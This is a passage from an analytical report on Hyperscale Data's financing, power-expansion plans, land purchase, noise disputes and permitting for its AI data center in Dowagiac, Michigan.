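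Hyperscale Data may have repaid this debt by now. It cut its borrowings in August, and from December 2, 2026, it could repay these notes in full if it met certain conditions. The final Bitcoin sale also raised $16.0 million, almost exactly the collateral's value of $15.96 million, though that could easily be a coincidence. Michigan's county land records would show whether the debt was repaid, because a lender normally records a release when a borrower pays off a mortgage.

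### The search for a long-term loan

On October 28, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it had engaged Newmark, a commercial real estate firm, to arrange long-term debt for the Michigan data center. It called the financing "non-dilutive," meaning it would involve no new shares. In June, the company had counted the extra debt against other sources of money. The fall in the share price probably explains the change, since raising $100 million by selling stock at 20 or 30 cents would require issuing roughly 330 to 500 million shares.

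Hyperscale Data hired Newmark to find a lender, but that doesn't commit anyone to lend. NewsBTC reported that the company had announced no loan terms as of November 12. Construction has therefore gone ahead without any known long-term loan.

Once both phases are running, the contract could support a loan of about the size needed. Repaying $100 million over ten years at 10 percent takes about $16 million a year. If the customer pays for electricity separately, Alliance's contribution of $36 million to $48 million a year would be two to three times that, which most lenders would find comfortable. If the fee has to cover electricity, the contribution falls to between $18 million and $30 million, and the lower figure leaves almost no margin.

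With Phase 1 alone, all of these amounts are halved, and Alliance might earn as little as $9 million a year against payments of $16 million. A cautious lender would wait for both phases or release the money in stages, which would not help much with equipment that Alliance has to buy before the money arrives. The lender would also want the first claim on the property, so JGB would have to be paid off or accept a lower-ranking claim.

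A completed loan would also mean that an outside lender had finally vetted the customer and the full contract. An interest rate of 8 percent would suggest that the lender trusted the customer, while 15 percent would suggest that it was relying mostly on the collateral.

The construction cost is modest compared with the expected income. Fees averaging $60 million a year would equal a cost of $100 million to $120 million within two years. Alliance's income after running costs would take between two and three and a half years to cover it if the customer pays for electricity, and up to nearly seven if the fee includes electricity. Interest, tax and any overrun would lengthen these periods. The company's difficulty is financing the months before the fees start.

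The company has also talked about selling the whole site. In September, Hyperscale Data (2026) set a minimum price of $750 million and said management believed the value could reach $1.25 billion or more. The minimum is more than two and a half times the $282 million at which the market had valued the entire group. It is also well above the $448 million present value of 20 years of flat fees, discounted at 12 percent and before any costs. Expansion that has no power yet would have to account for most of the difference. If management believes the site is worth $750 million, selling shares at these prices makes even less sense.

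### Swapping common shares for preferred stock

In its latest financial move, on November 20, Hyperscale Data (2026) offered to take back up to 192.3 million of its common shares in exchange for units of cash and a new 12 percent preferred stock. The offer, which the company values at $50 million, or $0.26 a share, will use money rather than raise it. US rules require such an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, so the result can't be known before about December 18.

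Taking back shares has the opposite effect of dilution, because shareholders who keep theirs own a larger percentage of the company. If the company had 500 million shares and took back all 192.3 million, a 1 percent holder who kept their shares would own about 1.6 percent. However, there would also be a new group of preferred shareholders, who are paid before common shareholders. If the whole $50 million were preferred stock, the dividends would be $6 million a year, with no end date. Paying part of it in cash would lower the dividends, but that cash would come out of the same funds as the construction.

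Whether the remaining shareholders benefit from the buyback depends partly on the price at which the company sold shares earlier in the year. Buying back at $0.26 would be an excellent trade if the company had sold at $0.60, and a poor one if it had sold at $0.19. Even a good trade would be strangely timed, because Phase 1 is late, Phase 2 still needs money, and Newmark is trying to persuade lenders that the company can handle more fixed payments.

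### Little help from the other businesses

Third-quarter revenue of $44.8 million might suggest that the rest of the group can help pay for Dowagiac. In April, Hyperscale Data (2026) attributed a similar rise in first-quarter revenue, to about $44.0 million, mainly to its lending subsidiary and to Gresham Worldwide, an electronics and defense business. Gresham alone added about $10 million after it emerged from bankruptcy. The third-quarter increase probably has much the same origin, because group revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $24.3 million, according to Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025).

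Compared with the previous quarter, revenue grew about 28 percent rather than 84 percent. The company had revenue of $78.9 million in the first half, including $44.0 million in the first quarter, which leaves about $35 million for the second. In April it projected revenue of at least $180 million for 2026. To reach that, it would need about $56 million in the fourth quarter, when its Michigan mine is shut.

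Revenue also isn't spare cash, and the group lost $54.1 million in the first half of the year. Companies must warn investors of a "going-concern doubt" when there is substantial doubt that they can meet their obligations over the next year. There have been such doubts about Hyperscale Data before, though Quartr reports that share sales and the conversion of debt into shares had eased them by late 2025. A year later, the Bitcoin is gone and the project is behind schedule, so the liquidity note in the latest quarterly report is worth reading carefully.

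The company's annual filings also cover legal proceedings. US rules require listed companies to disclose certain court and regulatory sanctions imposed on their directors and executives in the past ten years. Management's record matters more than usual here because shareholders are relying on management to have vetted the customer.

The planned separation of Ault Capital Group would take the lending and electronics businesses out of the company, but the expected date keeps changing. In late 2025 the company planned to divest its non-core businesses in 2026. By June 2026 it expected the separation in the second quarter of 2027, and by November it gave only the year, 2027.

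The delay matters to Dowagiac because Alliance owes money to Ault Lending, one of the businesses due to leave. The December 2025 filing mentions this debt only to say that it ranks behind JGB's, and gives no amount. Alliance and Ault Lending now belong to the same group. Unless Alliance repays the debt or the group cancels it first, the separation would leave the data center owing money to a separate company with different shareholders.

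## What expansion beyond 20 megawatts would need

The Dowagiac campus has enough electricity for the 20 megawatts under contract and very little more. Hyperscale Data plans to provide the same customer with 52 megawatts, worth about $3 billion over the maximum term, and eventually to have a site that can draw 340 megawatts. In August, Hyperscale Data (2026) wrote that the $3 billion deal would use only about 20 percent of the campus's "contemplated capacity" and leave the rest for other customers.

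The percentage is correct if power usage effectiveness (PUE) is about 1.3. But a fifth of 340 megawatts is 68 megawatts, more than twice the site's supply of about 30.

### Where the extra power would come from

Under its 2025 plan, the company would add about 40 megawatts from natural gas, then raise the grid connection from about 30 megawatts to 300.

The gas alone would bring the supply to 70 megawatts, just enough for the 68 that the neocloud's computers would draw. That may explain why the customer's right of first offer covers 32 megawatts, which is otherwise an odd number. But there would be almost no margin, and if the PUE rose to 1.45 on a hot afternoon, the site would need about 75 megawatts.

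The company says the 40 megawatts would come from the local gas utility, SEMCO Energy, but a gas utility delivers fuel, not electricity. Somebody has to buy engines or turbines, install them at the site and run them continuously on roughly 8 million cubic feet of gas a day. Engines also need regular maintenance, so a dependable 40 megawatts requires spare machines. In July 2025 Alliance signed a design agreement with SEMCO. Such an agreement normally covers engineering and leaves construction and fuel supply to later contracts.

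| Addition | Stage the company has announced | Expected time to complete | Earliest date if signed in December 2026 | Date implied by the 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 megawatts from gas | Design agreement | 18 months from final agreements | June 2028 | About March 2027 |
| Grid connection raised to 300 megawatts | Agreement in principle | 44 months from a formal authorization | August 2030 | 2029 |

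The 18-month figure for gas comes from *Hyperscale Data plans power expansion at Michigan facility to 340 MW*, which reports on a 2025 letter to stockholders. According to DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data Planning Major Expansion of Michigan AI Data Center by 2029* (2025), the company expected at the time to have 70 megawatts within 20 months of signing with the utility and securing funding, and all 340 within 44 months. Alliance would have had to sign the final gas agreements by about September 2025 to have the gas supply running by March 2027.

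It probably hasn't signed them or the grid authorization. DatacenterDynamics reported early in 2025 that Alliance and the electric utility were still negotiating the authorization. In September 2026 Hyperscale Data still called the extra capacity "planned" and its expansion concepts "preliminary," and warned that the capacity might never be available, financed or approved. Neither that release nor the one in August gives a completion date. The company issued a press release when its board began to consider a sale, so it would very likely have announced a signed agreement for 300 megawatts. For the same reason, construction on the gas supply has probably not begun.

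Money may be holding up the grid authorization. Three hundred megawatts is about what 230,000 American homes use, and Dowagiac has fewer than 6,000 people. A utility that builds lines and substations for one customer usually wants that customer to pay in advance, post collateral or guarantee a minimum bill, because otherwise its other customers pay if the data center is never built. Hyperscale Data would struggle to offer any of these. Its existing funds were not enough for the next 12 months even without a larger connection, according to Quartr's summary of its second-quarter results.

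### Whether the $3 billion can still happen

According to the 8-K, the $3 billion estimate depends on the customer taking the extra 32 megawatts by June 23, 2028. If Alliance signed the final gas agreements today and everything went to plan, the gas supply would be ready only about three weeks before that date.

The customer could presumably ask for the capacity before the power arrives, so the deadline doesn't rule out the expansion. But a neocloud would take a considerable risk by ordering chips for a hall whose electricity depended on an unbuilt gas plant, particularly after Alliance had delivered Phase 1 months late.

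A late start would also reduce the total. At the original deal's average price of $250 per kilowatt-month, 32 megawatts would bring in $96 million a year, so the company's extra $1.8 billion equals just under 19 years of fees. If the extra capacity is on the same contract, which can run to the end of 2046, those fees would have to start in about April 2028 to reach that total. If the extra computers had to wait for the larger grid connection in August 2030, they would bring in about $1.6 billion. The timing therefore matters less to the estimate than whether the power comes at all.

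### The customer that was weeks away from signing

On July 15, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it had "a high degree of confidence" that it would sign an agreement "in the coming weeks" with a California AI company, which would be its second AI customer. Horne, the chief executive, said the deal would be smaller than the June contract but strategically significant, because Hyperscale Data would sell the computing itself.

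More than 20 weeks later, the company does not appear to have announced a signing. It promoted the campus at length in its August and September releases but named no contract there except the one from June. The talks may be continuing, or the deal may have failed. Either way, investors should give little weight to the company's confidence about unsigned agreements.

It is also unclear how the company would have carried out the deal. According to the July release, it would provide the services from the Michigan campus, which will have about 4 megawatts to spare once both phases are running. That would support about 3 megawatts of computers in cool weather and perhaps none on the hottest days. Because Hyperscale Data would be selling computing, it would also have to buy or lease the chips. One megawatt of chips, at roughly $35 million, would cost slightly more than all the cash the company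 held at the start of November.

### Forty-eight acres of forest

On June 26, three days after signing the neocloud contract, the company announced that it had completed its purchase of the 48.5 acres next to the site, but did not disclose the price. The land is mostly woods, with a lake where generations of local people have played, according to one neighbor.

Management has given different reasons for buying the land. When the company announced the purchase in the spring, Horne said the land would provide "additional space and the opportunity for future development," as quoted in Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale Data announces planned land acquisition* (2026). In June, executive chairman Ault called it a natural, long-term buffer but also linked it to the company's expansion plans, according to DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data's Michigan AI Data Center Doubles its Land Holdings*. By July 13, Horne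 was telling residents the company had bought it to please the former owner and keep a buffer. He didn't explain where a much larger data center would go.

The existing building is big enough for 52 megawatts. The company is refitting about 60,000 square feet for the first 20 megawatts, or 3,000 square feet per megawatt. At that rate, 52 megawatts would need about 156,000 of the building's 617,000 square feet, which leaves plenty of room for the robot assembly and testing the company also plans there.

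At a PUE of 1.3, the 340-megawatt plan would support about 260 megawatts of computers, which would need nearly 800,000 square feet at the same density. The company would have to pack the computers more tightly or put up another building. About 20 of the original 34.5 acres lie outside the factory, so the company might be able to expand without clearing the forest, but coolers, generators and a large substation would also need space there. Residents have reason to ask the company to make its buffer promise legally binding, for example through a conservation easement.

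### Noise and the neighbors

Louise Avenue, a street with more than 30 homes, is within 300 feet of the data center, according to Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale Data Inc. finalizes data center campus expansion in Dowagiac*. Residents had complained for months about the Bitcoin mine, which drew in cooling air through an open wall facing the street.

Two of them sued Alliance in federal court on May 26. They allege that the noise is a nuisance that also affects 1,300 other residential properties within a mile, as ABC57's *Residents file class action lawsuit against Hyperscale Data Center in Dowagiac* reports. The suit seeks compensation for property damage, and the lawyers told residents that a court could take up to a year to decide whether to certify it as a class action. If the owners of the 1,300 properties received $5,000 each, the total would be $6.5 million, which would hurt Hyperscale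 Data but wouldn't by itself prevent an expansion.

The city's noise limits could be a bigger obstacle. They are 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, and the city has issued notices of violation, which the company is contesting. Residents' own figures are 50 to 62 decibels around the clock (Planet Detroit, 2026). The top of that range would meet the daytime limit but exceed the nighttime limit by 7 decibels, which is five times the sound power because decibels are logarithmic.

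On August 10 the council approved $10,000 for a sound engineer to help build the city's case, according to Watershed Voice's *Dowagiac council approves $10K for sound study at data center* (2026). Three weeks later the company switched off every mining machine. Measurements taken after that would be weak evidence of the noise that led to the earlier notices, but they would be a useful baseline for judging noise from the AI data center.

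Horne answered residents on July 13 in a school auditorium with about 300 people. He admitted that the cooling system was the main source of the noise, and promised to end mining within three months, seal the open wall and build a permanent wall on the Louise Avenue side. The company ended mining before that deadline. Horne also offered to buy nearby homes at fair market value and pay moving costs. Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale CEO breaks silence at contentious Dowagiac city council meeting* (2026) reports that one Louise Avenue resident replied that he would want more than three times what his home was worth.

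Horne's best defense on noise may work against the expansion. ABC57's *Hyperscale CEO hears residents concerns over expanding Dowagiac Data Center* reports that, according to Horne, sound engineers measured levels close to the city's limits even when the mining machines were off, which he took to mean that other sources add to the noise in the area. But if the background is already close to the limit, there is little room for new equipment. Two equally loud sources together are 3 decibels louder than either alone, so coolers producing 54 decibels at a house where the background was also 54 would bring the total to 57, over the night limit.

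The wall will muffle the fans inside the building, but not the AI data center's outdoor coolers or gas engines running all night. Coolers that evaporate water can often be quieter than dry ones because they need less airflow. But they would use about half a million gallons of water a day if evaporation carried off all the heat from 52 megawatts of computers. The city should therefore ask about the choice of cooler before it approves anything.

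Horne emphasized jobs more than taxes when he made the economic case to the town. He said the move to AI and robotics could create about 500 jobs, but he did not say how many would be permanent and had no plans to guarantee any for Dowagiac residents. Most would probably depend on the robotics business, since data centers employ few people once they are built. The 500 figure therefore probably overstates how many local jobs the neocloud contract would create.

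### Which permits and votes an expansion would need

The city has had little to vote on so far because its review of an expansion starts only when the company submits formal plans. Mayor Patrick Bakeman said the city was still awaiting those plans, according to ABC57's *City of Dowagiac confirms no formal plans submitted for data center expansion*.

The first 20 megawatts probably needed no council vote, because they are going into an industrial building that already housed computers. Such work normally requires the state air permit for backup generators, along with building, electrical and mechanical permits, which city or county staff can issue if the plans meet the code. The July 13 meeting was a presentation, and the council wasn't deciding whether to allow the contract.

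Officials would have more say over an expansion. Gas engines that run all year emit far more than backup generators that run for a few hours a month, so their air permit would be harder to get and could well involve a public comment period. The city would normally have to approve a site plan for a new building or substation. Clearing the forest might require rezoning, which usually takes a council vote, and might also require state approval if there are wetlands around the lake.

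The council turned down residents' petition for a moratorium on data center expansion, and Bakeman still opposes one, arguing that the city can rely on its noise ordinance. But at the same meeting the council voted unanimously to review its industrial zoning rules, especially on noise, according to ABC57's *Dowagiac City Council denies a petition for a Moratorium*. Tighter rules could make a big difference. Across the state, Pittsfield Township has proposed a limit of 50 decibels at the property line, the lowest level that Dowagiac residents report.

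The company has also lost some goodwill. City officials learned of the land purchase from the public announcement, and Bakeman then wrote an open letter criticizing the company's "vague" statements and giving it 45 days to provide more information. On the last day, the company agreed to schedule a meeting. The Pokagon Band of Potawatomi, a Native American tribe based in Dowagiac, backed the city's request, according to ABC57's *Pokagon Band, city of Dowagiac continue calls for data center transparency*. This doesn't give the city legal grounds to refuse a permit, but a council facing 300 angry residents is likely to attach strict conditions.

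### How to tell when the plan has become a project

The most useful sign would be a signed letter of authorization with the electric utility, because it starts the 44-month period. A good announcement would give the signing date, the number of megawatts and what Alliance must pay if it backs out. For gas, the equivalent is a final supply agreement together with an order for engines, and another agreement in principle would add almost no evidence that the expansion will happen.

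Companies have less room to exaggerate in permit applications than in press releases. An air permit application has to specify the engines and their emissions, so it would show whether the company was preparing for 40 megawatts. Site plans would show whether it was preparing to add buildings and how they would affect the forest.

Equipment orders matter only if the company has paid deposits on them. The equipment it bought by May was for a 30-megawatt site, so it isn't evidence of an expansion. A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so a company that hasn't ordered one is unlikely to connect 300 megawatts soon after its utility finishes the lines.

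Paying for the expansion would be the hardest part. At the $5 million to $6 million per megawatt that the company has budgeted for the first 20 megawatts, another 32 megawatts would cost $160 million to $192 million. At the $8 million to $10 million per megawatt that TeraWulf expected to pay in Texas, they would cost $256 million to $320 million, and the gas engines might add $40 million to $80 million. Filling the whole 340-megawatt site would cost roughly $2 billion. Hyperscale Data had $50.6 million in cash and Bitcoin at the start of November, and it needs most of that for the current work.

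A partner or buyer could supply the money. The company hired an investment bank in 2025 to look for joint ventures and other funding for the campus. In August 2026 its board began another review, which could end in a sale, a lease or a partnership. The board set no timetable. Any serious investor will want to see Phase 1 running and a formal request from the neocloud for the other 32 megawatts before paying for that capacity.
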